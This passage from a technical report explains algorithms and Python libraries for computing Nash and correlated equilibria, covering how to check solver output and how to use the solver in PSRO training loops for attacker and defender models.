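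Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham developed a search that stops at the first equilibrium it finds. It goes through pairs of supports, one for each player, trying those of equal size before those of unequal size, and small ones before large ones. It skips any pair that includes a strategy that does worse than some other strategy against everything the opponent might still use. For each remaining pair, it solves a small linear program to look for probabilities that form an equilibrium, so it also works in degenerate games.

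Searching over supports is fast when some equilibrium has small supports. A 100 × 100 game has 10,000 pairs of single strategies, 24.5 million pairs of supports of size two and 26 billion of size three. Without much pruning, the search would get no further than size two or three in reasonable time. Random games with independent payoffs often have equilibria with supports this small, but games with negatively correlated payoffs tend to have equilibria with much larger supports.

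### Choosing among equilibria, or listing them all

Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer turned the equilibrium conditions into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be 0 or 1. Let u be the row player's best payoff and give each row i a variable g_i that is 1 if the row player may use the row. With K at least as large as the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in A, the conditions are

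x_i ≤ g_i and 0 ≤ u − (Ay)_i ≤ K(1 − g_i).

If g_i = 1, the second condition makes row i a best response. If g_i = 0, row i is unplayed and can earn less. The columns have similar conditions, with v as the column player's best payoff. A solver then branches on the 0–1 variables and discards groups of supports when it can show that none of them gives an equilibrium.

This method has the advantage of letting the user choose which equilibrium they want. At an equilibrium, the players' total payoff is u + v, which is linear, so the solver can maximise it. In the example game, maximising the total selects ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)), where it is 6.4, over the equilibria with totals of 6 and 17/3. In Wilson's 3 × 3 game, it would find the equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 2, which Lemke–Howson cannot reach from (0, 0) even with restarts.

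Controlling which equilibrium is found can take exponential time. Even deciding whether any equilibrium uses a given strategy is NP-complete, as Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*. A user should therefore set a time limit.

To find every equilibrium, a program can list the vertices of the polytopes P and Q with their labels, then match each vertex of P with any vertex of Q that supplies the missing labels. This usually examines fewer candidates than support enumeration, because the inequalities defining the polytopes already include von Stengel's last test, that no other strategy earns more. For example, the point y = (1/2, 1/2) that failed above does not correspond to a vertex of Q. A 10 × 10 game has 184,755 pairs of supports, but each of its polytopes has at most 4,004 vertices. For a 20 × 20 game, the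 limit is about 40 million vertices per polytope.

In a degenerate game, the program matches faces of the polytopes as well as single vertices, so it can describe whole sets of equilibria. In the modified example game with the tie in row 1, the segment of equilibria is one vertex of P paired with an edge of Q.

### Published comparisons on general-sum games

Codenotti and colleagues summarise experiments that the inventors of these methods ran. The Porter–Nudelman–Shoham search was faster than both Lemke–Howson and mixed-integer programming on games whose equilibria have small supports of similar size, such as uniformly random games. Lemke–Howson was the fastest of the three on games with medium-sized supports. The second finding is more relevant to attackers and defenders with partly opposed payoffs.

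Those experiments used the version of Lemke–Howson in Gambit at the time, and Codenotti and colleagues found their code significantly faster. On uniformly random games with more than 100 strategies per player, Gambit failed to solve a sizeable share within 120 seconds. With a limit on the number of pivots per label, their code can solve such games in a reasonable time even with more than 1,000 strategies per player. Lemke–Howson may therefore do better on random games than the early results suggest. These results don't cover current versions of any of the programs, so someone with many similar games to solve should time the candidates on a sample.

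### Learning by repeated play

Learning dynamics avoid solving equations. In regret matching, both players play the game many times, and each tracks the regret for every pure strategy, which is how much more that strategy would have earned so far than the player actually earned. In the next round, the player mixes over the strategies with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets. After T rounds, the largest regret is at most a constant times √T, so the average regret per round falls like 1/√T.

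In a zero-sum game, the players' average mixtures form an approximate equilibrium if both players have low average regret. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Let x̄ and ȳ be the row and column players' average mixtures, and let w be the row player's average payoff. Then no row earns more than w + ε against ȳ, and x̄ earns at least w − ε against every column, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by leaving (x̄, ȳ). Each round needs only the products Ay and xᵀB, which makes the method attractive for very large games. But going by the bound, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds, so linear programming is better for a matrix that fits in memory.

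This proof fails in general-sum games. The players' choices can become correlated over the rounds, and x̄ and ȳ lose that correlation. In Shapley's 3 × 3 example from 1964, the row player gets 1 for matching the column player's number, and the column player gets 1 for choosing the next number up, with 1 following 3. Play keeps cycling through the six cells where one player gets 1. These cells give each player an average of 1/2, while the game's only equilibrium, the uniform mixture, gives each player 1/3.

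Sychrovský and colleagues trained a neural network to reduce this correlation. The network predicts the regrets of the next round rather than an equilibrium, and regret matching then chooses a mixture as if those regrets had already occurred. The √T bound holds for any bounded predictions, even those of a badly trained network. Training penalises the mutual information between the two players' choices, which measures how much one player's choice reveals about the other's. If the mutual information is at most ε over the whole run and no payoff is larger than M in absolute value, the average mixtures have a regret of at most 2M√(2ε) plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T.

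They tested the method on two families of general-sum games. The first adds a random bonus of up to 1/2 to both players' payoffs in one cell of Shapley's game, so the equilibrium is no longer uniform. The second is Leduc poker, a small benchmark game, modified to give lower payoffs for ties. The table shows how often selected methods brought both players' regret below a threshold within 16,384 rounds for the Shapley games and 262,144 for poker. The "plus" versions of regret matching reset negative regret totals to zero, and Hedge weights strategies exponentially by their past payoffs.

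| Method | Shapley games, 0.01 | Shapley games, 0.00001 | Poker, 0.01 | Poker, 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret matching | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Regret matching, plus | 9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Predictive regret matching, plus | 9% | 0% | 100% | 16% |
| Hedge | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained network, plus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

None of the untrained methods did well on both families, so results on one kind of game don't reliably predict results on another. Similarly, the network trained on Shapley games with a bonus no longer converged to an equilibrium when Sychrovský and colleagues replaced the bonus with a penalty. In PSRO, the restricted game changes with every model added, so a network trained on early games might fail on later ones.

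Sychrovský and colleagues compared their network only with other learning dynamics. On a 3 × 3 game, Lemke–Howson needs at most 14 pivots and returns an exact equilibrium, while the network takes about ten minutes to train. Learning dynamics, trained or untrained, are more useful when the payoff matrix is too large to write down. In three-player Leduc poker, where each player has about 10⁴⁷² pure strategies, the trained network reached a regret of 0.001, compared with 0.004 for the best untrained method.

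### When a correlated equilibrium is enough

In general-sum games, the distribution of past play under regret matching converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over the cells of the game. Suppose a mediator draws a cell from such a distribution and tells each player only their own action. In a correlated equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating after hearing this recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker because it requires only that neither player can gain by committing to a different action before hearing it.

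Let p_ij be the probability of cell (i, j). The row player obeys a recommendation to play row i if

Σ_j p_ij (a_ij − a_kj) ≥ 0 for every other row k,

and the column player has similar conditions. These are all linear in p, so a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium that maximises total payoff or any other linear measure. For a 100 × 100 game, it has 10,000 variables and 19,800 conditions of this kind. This avoids the PPAD-hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium.

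In the 3 × 2 example game, the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium is 6.8, compared with 6.4 in the best Nash equilibrium. The mediator draws row 1 with column 1 or row 2 with column 2, each with probability 2/5, and row 2 with column 1 with probability 1/5. The row player gets 3.6 and the column player 3.2.

A correlated equilibrium is enough if something can act as the mediator. A trainer who only needs to pair saved attackers with saved defenders for the next round can draw the pairs jointly. An outside attacker won't follow the trainer's recommendations, so someone deploying a mixture of defenders needs a strategy that works without a mediator. If the players in the example drew independently from their marginal distributions, x would be (2/5, 3/5, 0) and y would be (3/5, 2/5). The column player could then gain 0.48 by switching to column 2. This problem does not arise in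 a zero-sum game, because the marginal distributions of any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

### Which method to use

The sizes below are rough guides based on the counts and timings above. The polynomial-time approximation algorithms do not appear, because a regret guarantee of 0.31 is too weak for most uses.

| Game | Size | What the user wants | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
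| Zero-sum or equivalent | Matrix fits in memory | An equilibrium | Linear programming |
| Zero-sum | Too large for a matrix | An approximate equilibrium | Regret matching |
| Any | Matrix fits in memory | A guaranteed payoff for one player | Linear programming on that player's matrix |
| General-sum, small supports likely | Up to about 1,000 strategies each | One equilibrium | Porter–Nudelman–Shoham search, or Lemke–Howson with a pivot limit |
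| General-sum, partly opposed payoffs | Up to about 100 strategies each | One equilibrium | Lemke–Howson, changing the label if a run is slow |
| General-sum | Up to a few dozen strategies each | The best equilibrium by a linear measure | Mixed-integer programming with a time limit |
| General-sum | Up to about 20 strategies each | All equilibria | Vertex enumeration |
| General-sum, choices drawn jointly | Up to about 100 strategies each | A joint distribution | Linear programming for a correlated equilibrium |
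| General-sum | Too large for a matrix | An approximate equilibrium | Learning dynamics, followed by a check of both players' regret |

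## Running a library implementation and checking its answer

Someone who has chosen Lemke–Howson for a general-sum game can use the implementation in Nashpy, QuantEcon or Gambit instead of programming the pivots. OpenSpiel, a collection of games and algorithms for reinforcement learning research, calls Nashpy's version. A separate program, lrsnash, lists all the equilibria by vertex enumeration. Two of these programs can return different equilibria of the same game because their defaults differ.

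### What each program runs

| Program | Latest release | Method | Arithmetic | Ties | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nashpy | 0.0.43, November 2025 | Lemke–Howson from one label | Integer pivoting in NumPy arrays | Lexicographic test by default | One pair (x, y) |
| QuantEcon.py | 0.11.3, July 2026 | Lemke–Howson from one label | Floating point | Lexicographic test | One pair, with details on request |
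| Gambit | 17.0.0-beta.1, September 2026 | Lemke–Howson with restarts | Exact fractions by default | Not documented | All equilibria the restarts reach |
| lrsnash | lrslib 7.3, May 2024 | Vertex enumeration | Exact fractions | Lists the corners of each set of equilibria | All such corners |

In Nashpy, the function `lemke_howson` drops the label of row 1 unless the user chooses another, and it has no limit on the number of pivots. A second function runs the algorithm from (0, 0) once for each label. Nashpy's *Solve with Lemke Howson* demonstrates this second function on matching pennies, where it prints the only equilibrium four times, once per label. The function does not restart from the equilibria it finds, so on the 3 × 2 example game it gives five results but only two different equilibria. The newest version listed on the *nashpy* page of piwheels, a Python package index, is 0.0.43.

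QuantEcon also starts from row 1 by default, and stops after a million pivots if the path has not ended. Its `capping` option applies the pivot cap that Codenotti and colleagues proposed. QuantEcon's *Software releases* (2026) dates version 0.11.3 to 8 July.

The function `lcp_solve` in Gambit has no argument for the missing label. In the example game it returns all three equilibria, unless the user sets `stop_after` to a smaller number. Gambit's *Install* lists 17.0.0-beta.1 as the current stable release, although it is labeled a beta. The last release without an alpha or beta label is 16.7.0, from 11 July 2026. Version 17 removes the Python classes for players and strategies, so scripts written for version 16 may stop working.

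The program lrsnash is part of lrslib (2024), whose newest Linux binaries are version 7.3. It reads a text file with the size of the game and the two matrices. Its output is easy to misread because each line gives a player's number and mixture, then the other player's payoff. Avis and Lensberg, in *Man page of lrsnash*, give a 3 × 2 example whose first equilibrium is printed as `2 1/3 2/3 4` and `1 2/3 1/3 0 2/3`. The first line is the column player's, so the 4 at its end is the row player's payoff. In this format, the mixed equilibrium with payoffs 4 and 12/5 in the report's example game is `2 1/3 2/3 4` and `1 0 3/5 2/5 12/5`.

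OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* lists its method as "Lemke-Howson (via nashpy)", so its arithmetic and tie-breaking depend on the installed version of Nashpy.

### The example game with two missing labels

The libraries' Python functions number labels from 0, so rows 1, 2 and 3 of the example game have labels 0, 1 and 2, and the columns have labels 3 and 4. These calls use Nashpy, and the comments show the expected output, rounded.

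```python
import numpy as np
import nashpy

A = np.array([[3, 3], [2, 5], [0, 6]])
B = np.array([[3, 2], [2, 4], [3, 0]])
game = nashpy.Game(A, B)

game.lemke_howson(initial_dropped_label=0)
# x = (1, 0, 0), y = (1, 0)

game.lemke_howson(initial_dropped_label=1)
# x = (0, 0.6, 0.4), y = (0.333, 0.667)
```

QuantEcon takes the payoffs cell by cell, and with `full_output=True` it also reports how the run went.

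```python
from quantecon.game_theory import NormalFormGame, lemke_howson

g = NormalFormGame([[(3, 3), (3, 2)],
                    [(2, 2), (5, 4)],
                    [(0, 3), (6, 0)]])
(x, y), result = lemke_howson(g, init_pivot=1, full_output=True)
```

Here x and y should match the second Nashpy answer, `result.converged` should be true, and `result.num_iter` should be 4, the number of pivots in the path worked by hand. The example in QuantEcon's documentation is almost the same, but two of the column player's payoffs are different, so it gives x = (0, 1/3, 2/3).

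QuantEcon also has a Julia version, which counts from 1. Its default is `init_pivot=1`, according to QuantEcon's *Computing Nash Equilibria*. That setting means row 1 in Julia but row 2 in Python, so copying it from one language to the other gives a different equilibrium of the example game.

### The check to run every time

A returned pair must first be a pair of mixed strategies. Each vector needs the right length, no negative entries and a sum of 1. Then compute both players' regrets:

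row regret = max(Ay) − xᵀAy and column regret = max(Bᵀx) − xᵀBy.

Both are zero exactly when (x, y) is an equilibrium.

```python
def regrets(A, B, x, y, tol=1e-9):
    assert A.shape == B.shape == (len(x), len(y))
    for p in (x, y):
        assert p.min() >= -tol and abs(p.sum() - 1) <= tol
    return max(A @ y) - x @ A @ y, max(B.T @ x) - x @ B @ y
```

The table shows the formulas applied to the correct answer for missing label 2 and to the pair that QuantEcon's code returns when `max_iter=2` stops the same run halfway.

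| | Correct answer | Run stopped after two pivots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| y | (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 1) |
| Ay | (3, 4, 4) | (3, 5, 6) |
| xᵀAy | 4 | 5 |
| Row regret | 0 | 1 |
| Bᵀx | (12/5, 12/5) | (2, 4) |
| xᵀBy | 12/5 | 4 |
| Column regret | 0 | 0 |

The stopped run's output looks like an ordinary pure equilibrium. Each strategy's entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the column player has no regret. Only the row player's regret of 1 shows that the answer is wrong, so the check has to cover both players.

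In floating point, rounding can make the regrets of a correct answer slightly above or below zero. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the regrets allows for this and is far smaller than the error in the scores. For example, a success rate of 50% measured on 400 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

The check requires little more than the two products Ay and Bᵀx. In an n × n game, these take about 2n² multiplications, roughly the work of a single pivot. QuantEcon has a built-in test, `g.is_nash`, but it returns only true or false. The size of the regret helps distinguish a rounding error from a run that went wrong.

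### Duplicate strategies and malformed output

Two strategies in a restricted game can easily have identical payoffs, such as when the trainer saves the same model twice or scores two similar models on a small set of prompts. This makes the game degenerate. Nashpy's *Handle Degenerate games* gives a zero-sum 3 × 3 game in which rows 2 and 3 are the same. It shows Lemke–Howson returning x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and a single entry `nan` ("not a number") in place of y, although the game has equilibria such as x = (1/2, 1/2, 0) with y = (1/2, 1/2, 0). Nashpy's automated tests skip this example, so the current version may behave differently.

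Any ordering comparison with `nan` is false, so a program that rejects an answer only if its regret is greater than the tolerance will accept an answer whose regret is `nan`. The function above avoids this by asserting what must be true of a valid answer.

Degenerate games can also produce vectors of the wrong length. An older Nashpy test, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the nashpy.algorithms.lemke_howson.lemke_howson function in nashpy*, expects vectors with two and four entries from a 3 × 3 game. One row of that game is the row player's best choice against every column. That row gives the column player the same payoff in every column, and this three-way tie disrupted the pivoting.

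Nashpy warns about wrong lengths only if the lengths of x and y both differ from the number of rows. In the `nan` example, x has the correct length of three, so no warning would appear.

Deleting duplicates before solving removes the most common cause:

1. Delete a row if an earlier row has the same entries in both A and B. Do the same for columns.
2. Solve the smaller game.
3. Put the deleted strategies back with probability zero.

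The result is an equilibrium of the full game, because a deleted strategy has the same payoff as the copy that remains. Two rows that agree in A but not in B must both stay, because they give the column player different payoffs.

Deleting a row may leave other ties. In Nashpy's example, rows 1 and 2 still both earn 1 against column 3 once row 3 is gone, so the lexicographic option should stay on. If the answer still fails the check, the user can try a different missing label or a different program.

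A correct answer to a degenerate game may be one of infinitely many equilibria, and the program lrsnash can help check for this. QuantEcon's *lrsnash* describes a Python function that calls the program on games with integer payoffs and returns all the extreme equilibria as exact fractions. In the modified example game with a tie in row 1, the extreme equilibria are the two ends of the segment of equilibria and the equilibrium that mixes rows 2 and 3.

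### Rounding, overflow and runs that do not finish

According to QuantEcon's documentation, the routine is subject to numerical instability because it uses floating-point arithmetic. Loss of precision may show up as a regret well above the tolerance, a negative probability or a run that reaches the pivot limit. The remedy is to solve the game again in exact rational arithmetic with Gambit or lrsnash. The Gambit Project notes that rational arithmetic is generally slow and that floating point gives acceptable results for most games, so it makes sense to start with floating point and switch if the check fails.

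Nashpy's integer pivoting does not guarantee exact results either. It skips the division that keeps the entries short, so two-digit payoffs can grow into 16-digit entries after three pivots of the same tableau and 32-digit entries after four. A 32-digit entry is too long for a 64-bit number to hold exactly. Entries may be rounded or overflow on a long path, so the regret check is just as necessary here. QuantEcon or Gambit is a better choice for larger games.

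With its default settings, QuantEcon gives no warning when a run reaches its pivot limit, and it returns the unfinished vectors in the same form as an equilibrium. If the limit is a single pivot, one of the vectors is all zeros and fails the first part of the check. After two or more pivots, both vectors are usually valid mixed strategies, as in the table above. The user can detect an unfinished run by setting `full_output=True` and testing `result.converged`, and can then raise the limit or change the label.

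Nashpy, by contrast, has no limit, so a run that loops because of rounding never returns. Running it in a separate process with a time limit keeps it from blocking everything else.

Errors inside a solver can also go unreported. Until the first test release of version 17, in August 2026, Gambit's `lcp_solve` caught internal exceptions without reporting them, so a failed run could look like one that had found fewer equilibria. It now passes the exceptions on to the user.

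### A wrong matrix can pass the check

The regret check doesn't detect mistakes in the input matrices, because it uses the same matrices as the solver. If B has the wrong sign or is transposed, the solver returns an equilibrium of the wrong game, and both regrets are still zero.

Suppose someone passes −B instead of B for the example game, perhaps because the evaluation code records losses rather than rewards. With missing label 1, the run ends at row 3 against column 2. Checking this result with −B shows no regret. With the correct B, the column player gets 0 but could get 3 by switching to column 1, so the regret is 3.

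With missing label 2, the same mistake leads to ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)). This is also an equilibrium of the correct game, because changing the sign of B does not affect whether the two columns are equally good. It therefore passes even a check that uses the correct B. The only clue is that it has index −1 in the correct game, and no run from (0, 0) can end at an equilibrium with that index.

A transposed B is most likely with QuantEcon, which stores each player's payoffs with that player's own strategies as rows, so the column player's internal array for a 3 × 2 game is 2 × 3. If the game isn't square, a transposed B has the wrong shape and doesn't pass the check above. In a square game the shape stays the same, so nothing looks wrong. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which A has rows (3, 0) and (5, 1), and B has rows (3, 5) and (0, 1). If B is transposed, the solver returns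 row 2 against column 1, which has no regret under the transposed payoffs. In the real game the column player gets 0 there and could get 1 by switching.

The remedy is to test the input separately from the answer, by comparing the entries of A and B in an off-diagonal cell with the original scores of those two models against each other. Computing the regrets from the original scores instead of the arrays passed to the solver is safer still. The manual reproduced in lrslib's *lrsnash* lists a `-p` option that prints the payoff matrix.

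### Why people use an existing solver

The core of the algorithm takes perhaps fifty lines of code, and writing a version that works on nondegenerate games is a reasonable exercise. Handling ties is harder. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Nashpy* shows how long this took one library. Version 0.0.9 introduced the algorithm, and version 0.0.13 added a warning for "nonsensical output". Version 0.0.38, released about six years after version 0.0.9, added a degenerate game that broke the lexicographic code, along with a rewrite of that code. Someone who writes a new solver is likely to meet the same problems, for example in a restricted game with duplicate models.

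There is also little speed to gain. Any of these libraries can quickly solve a game between a few dozen saved models, unless the path is unusually long. Checking an equilibrium takes much less computation than finding one, so the user can verify a particular answer without having to trust the solver's code.

These tools also reuse each other's solvers. OpenSpiel relies on Nashpy, and QuantEcon's Python function calls lrsnash through Julia. Gambit used to include a 2016 copy of lrslib, but removed it in version 16.3.0 and now calls lrsnash as an external program.

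The post that announced Nashpy, *A linear algebraic implementation of support enumeration for the computation of equilibria* (2016), recommended Gambit for serious game-theoretic work and Nashpy for anyone who wanted a light package that was easy to install. Ease of installation is now a weaker reason to choose Nashpy, because a single `pip` command also installs Gambit's Python package. For a general-sum game where the choice of missing label matters, QuantEcon seems the best default. It lets the user choose the label and limit the pivots, and it can report whether the run finished. Gambit is good for checking QuantEcon's answer because it uses exact arithmetic.

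### What a library call can hide

The main argument against using a library is that a short call leaves important choices to defaults. In the example game, calling Nashpy or QuantEcon without a label gives row 1 against column 1, the column player's favourite equilibrium. If the user lists row 2 first in both matrices, the same call gives the mixed equilibrium that the row player prefers. The game is the same, but the default label now belongs to a different strategy. The order in which a program loads its saved models can therefore determine which equilibrium it uses.

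The `capping` option makes this harder to notice. If the run from the requested label reaches the cap, QuantEcon tries the next label, so the equilibrium it returns may come from a label the user didn't choose. The label it used appears only in the full output, as `result.init`.

Before version 16.5.0, Gambit's `lcp_solve` accepted but ignored a limit on the number of equilibria for games given as trees. Gambit now rejects the setting for such games.

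Any implementation has to pick a label and a rule for ties, so writing a new solver would not remove these choices. Setting them explicitly and saving them with the answer is enough. A usable record includes the two matrices in the order the solver received them, the library and its version, the model whose label the run dropped, the number of pivots, and both regrets. With these, someone else can repeat the run and try other labels to see whether a different equilibrium would have changed the result.

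## Putting the solver inside a training loop

In a training loop, the payoff matrices A and B are no longer fixed. The solver's mixtures determine which opponents the next models train against, and each new model adds a row or a column to the game. An unlucky choice of equilibrium in one round can therefore affect every later round.

### How training against the latest adversary goes in circles

Suppose a trainer has saved two defender models and two attacker models, and has scored every pairing. The two attacks have different stakes, so the attacker's payoffs are not the negatives of the defender's. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

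| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender 1 | 9, 1 | 3, 10 |
| Defender 2 | 4, 6 | 8, 0 |

If each side trains only against the other side's latest model, starting from defender 1, the successive best replies are attacker 2, defender 2, attacker 1 and defender 1. After four training runs, both sides are back where they started. Each new defender scores 8 or 9 against the attacker it trained on, then drops to 4 or 3 against the attacker's best reply.

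Researchers in co-evolution, who evolve several populations against each other, met the same problem before deep learning. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, describes how traits beat each other in a cycle and how populations lost a trait shortly before it became useful again. To address this, researchers kept an archive of old strategies and looked for an equilibrium mixture over it.

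The only equilibrium of this game is x = (0.4, 0.6) for the defender and y = (0.5, 0.5) for the attacker. Against x, attacker 1 earns 0.4·1 + 0.6·6 = 4 and attacker 2 earns 0.4·10 = 4, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. Against y, either defender earns 6. The cycling stops because neither side has a better reply among the saved models.

Training against the mixture can also find defenders that training against a single attacker would miss. Suppose a third defender scores 7 against both attackers. Training against attacker 1 alone would favour defender 1 over it, and training against attacker 2 alone would favour defender 2. Against the even mixture, the third defender still scores 7, while defenders 1 and 2 each average 6.

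### Double oracle and PSRO

In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors. The game is zero-sum and has far too many paths to list. But a path-planning program can quickly find the best path against any fixed distribution of sensors. A procedure of this kind is a response oracle, and the double oracle algorithm uses one for each player:

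1. Start with one strategy for each player.
2. Solve the restricted game formed by the strategies found so far, which gives a pair (x, y).
3. Search the full game for the row player's best response to y and the column player's best response to x.
4. If neither response improves on the current payoffs, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the restricted game and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, (x, y) is an equilibrium of the full game, because step 3 has compared it with every strategy. In a zero-sum game, the responses also give upper and lower bounds on the game's value in every round, so the user can stop early with a known bound on the error. A general-sum game has no single value, so the user has to rely on the two players' regrets instead.

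Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO as a generalisation of this loop. PSRO trains responses instead of computing them exactly, estimates payoffs by simulation, and allows any rule for choosing the mixtures. With a Nash solver as the rule, one round looks like this:

1. **Estimate payoffs.** Run every untested pair of saved models against each other many times, and enter the average payoffs in A and B.
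2. **Solve the restricted game.** Pass A and B to the solver, which returns x over the defenders and y over the attackers.
3. **Train a response to each mixture.** Train a new defender against attackers drawn from y, and a new attacker against defenders drawn from x. The saved models do not change.
4. **Measure the gains.** Compare the new defender's average payoff against y with xᵀAy, and the new attacker's average payoff against x with xᵀBy.
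5. **Add or stop.** If both gains are below a chosen tolerance, stop and keep (x, y). Otherwise, add the models that gained and return to step 1.

Lemke–Howson belongs only in step 2, and it neither reads nor changes the models' weights. The mixture y then determines which opponents the defender trains against, and x does the same for the attacker.

Other rules for weighting the models can replace the solver. Putting all the weight on the newest model gives training against the latest adversary, and equal weights give fictitious play, a classical learning method. Step 3 can be done without reinforcement learning. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses instructions to a language model as strategies, and finds a response by sampling new instructions and keeping the one that does best against the current equilibrium.

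### One round of the example

The first restricted game gives x = (0.4, 0.6) and y = (0.5, 0.5), with payoffs 6 and 4. Training against the even mixture of attackers produces the all-rounder, defender 3, which earns 7, so the defender's gain is 1. Suppose the attacker's training produces nothing that earns more than 4. The game then grows by only one row.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
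| Defender 1 | 9, 1 | 3, 10 |
| Defender 2 | 4, 6 | 8, 0 |
| Defender 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 2 |

We can follow Lemke–Howson from the label of the new row. The best reply to defender 3 is attacker 1, and the best reply to attacker 1 is defender 1. The defender mixes in defender 1 until both attackers earn the same, and the attacker then mixes in attacker 2 until defender 3 is as good as defender 1. After four pivots the path ends at

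x = (0.1, 0, 0.9) and y = (2/3, 1/3).

Against y, defenders 1 and 3 earn 7 and defender 2 earns 16/3. Against x, attacker 1 earns 0.1·1 + 0.9·3 = 2.8 and attacker 2 earns 0.1·10 + 0.9·2 = 2.8. This is the game's only equilibrium, so the algorithm reaches it whichever missing label we choose. The defender's payoff rose from 6 to 7 and the attacker's fell from 4 to 2.8.

In the next round, the new defender plays against attacker 1 in two thirds of its episodes, and the new attacker plays against defender 3 in nine tenths. With a tolerance of 0.1, the loop stops if the new defender earns no more than 7.1 and the new attacker no more than 2.9.

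### When the solver has to handle two matrices

If the trainer defines the attacker's reward as the negative of the defender's, it can use linear programming for step 2. It needs a general-sum solver when the rewards are not zero-sum and the game fails the equivalence test from the section on choosing a method.

The test gives different answers in the two rounds. In the earlier notation, the second row has d = 10 in A and d = −15 in B. These cancel when α = 3/2, so the 2 × 2 game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Defender 3 adds a row with d = 6 in A and d = −10 in B, which requires α = 5/3. No single α works for both rows, so the 3 × 2 game is not equivalent to a zero-sum game.

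A 2 × 2 game has only one such condition to meet, so a game in an early round can meet it by chance. A trainer who tests only the first game and finds that linear programming works will get wrong mixtures in later rounds.

The errors would be easy to miss. If the trainer solves the 3 × 2 game as a zero-sum game with the attacker's matrix, the linear program returns the correct x but y = (4/5, 1/5), so the next defender would train against attacker 1 too often. Against this y, defender 1 earns 7.8 and the mixture x earns 7.08, so the defender has a regret of 0.72 and the pair (x, y) is not an equilibrium. If the trainer uses the defender's matrix instead, the linear program puts all the weight on defender 3, and any y from (1/4, 3/4) to (2/3, 1/3) is optimal.

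That second answer is still the better choice if the defender wants a guaranteed payoff. Defender 3 earns 7 against either attacker, while the equilibrium mixture earns only 6.6 if the attacker is always attacker 2.

### Errors in the estimated payoffs

Step 1 yields averages over a finite number of encounters, so the solver works on an estimate Â of the true matrix A. Suppose every entry of Â is within ε of the true one. Averaging over a mixture cannot enlarge the error, because the weights sum to 1. If (x, y) is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, then for every row k

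(Ay)_k ≤ (Ây)_k + ε ≤ xᵀÂy + ε ≤ xᵀAy + 2ε.

The row player's true regret among the saved models is therefore at most 2ε, and the same argument with B gives the same bound for the column player. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) add the converse that every equilibrium of the true game has regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game.

The bound limits the regret but not the change in the mixtures, which can be large. Suppose noise changes the attacker's payoffs against defender 3 from (3, 2) to (2.4, 2.6), an error of 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 10. Attacker 2 is now the better reply to defender 3, and the solver returns x = (0, 1/31, 30/31) and y = (1/4, 3/4). The attacker's true regret at this pair is 27/31, or about 0.87, which is within the bound of 1.2. But y has changed from two thirds on attacker 1 to three quarters on attacker 2, so the next defender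 will train mostly against the wrong attack.

How many encounters are enough? If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the matrices hold N numbers in total, and all of them should be within ε with probability 1 − δ, a standard bound asks for

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

encounters per pair. With ten models on each side, N is 200. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,800 encounters for each of the 100 pairs, and the guarantee is a regret of at most 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many.

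A bound that uses the variance can require far fewer encounters. If the trainer knows that every payoff is a success or failure rate below 2%, as when strong defenders face weak attackers, about 260 encounters per pair are enough for the same ε.

Both figures are pessimistic because they cover the worst case in every cell at once. Resampling gives a more realistic picture. It draws new samples from the recorded encounters with replacement, rebuilds the matrices, and computes the regret of the original pair (x, y) in each rebuilt game. Wellman and colleagues show the difference on a small auction game with 20 samples per cell. The general bound allowed each payoff an error of about 5.6, too large to be useful at the scale of that game. Over 50 resampled games, the mean regret was 0.24, with a 95% level of 0.72, and the true regret was 0.01.

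Some cells also matter more than others. Each player's regret depends only on that player's own payoffs against the opposing models in use. In the 3 × 2 game, x gives defender 2 no weight, so the attacker's payoffs against defender 2 affect neither regret. Once a first estimate has shown which models are in use, extra encounters should go to the cells that affect the regrets.

### Near-duplicate models

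Late in a run, training often produces a model close to one already on the list. The user can delete exact copies before solving (see the previous section), but deleting a near-copy may lose a difference that matters.

Suppose the next round adds defender 4, with the same defender payoffs as defender 3, (7, 7), but attacker payoffs of (2.9, 2.1). Three defenders now tie at y = (2/3, 1/3), so the game is degenerate. Its equilibria form a segment from x = (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0) to x = (4/49, 0, 0, 45/49). Lemke–Howson returns one end, so the next attacker will train against defender 3 or defender 4 but never both. Which one depends on the tie-breaking rule or, if the measured payoffs differ slightly, on the noise.

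This matters because the two defenders may have different weaknesses to attacks that nobody has trained yet, even though they score equally against the two saved attackers. A simple remedy is to split the weight between near-copies after solving, so that the next attacker can probe both models. If the near-copies' payoffs differ by at most δ in both matrices, the split adds at most 2δ to either player's regret.

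### The missing label chooses the next opponent

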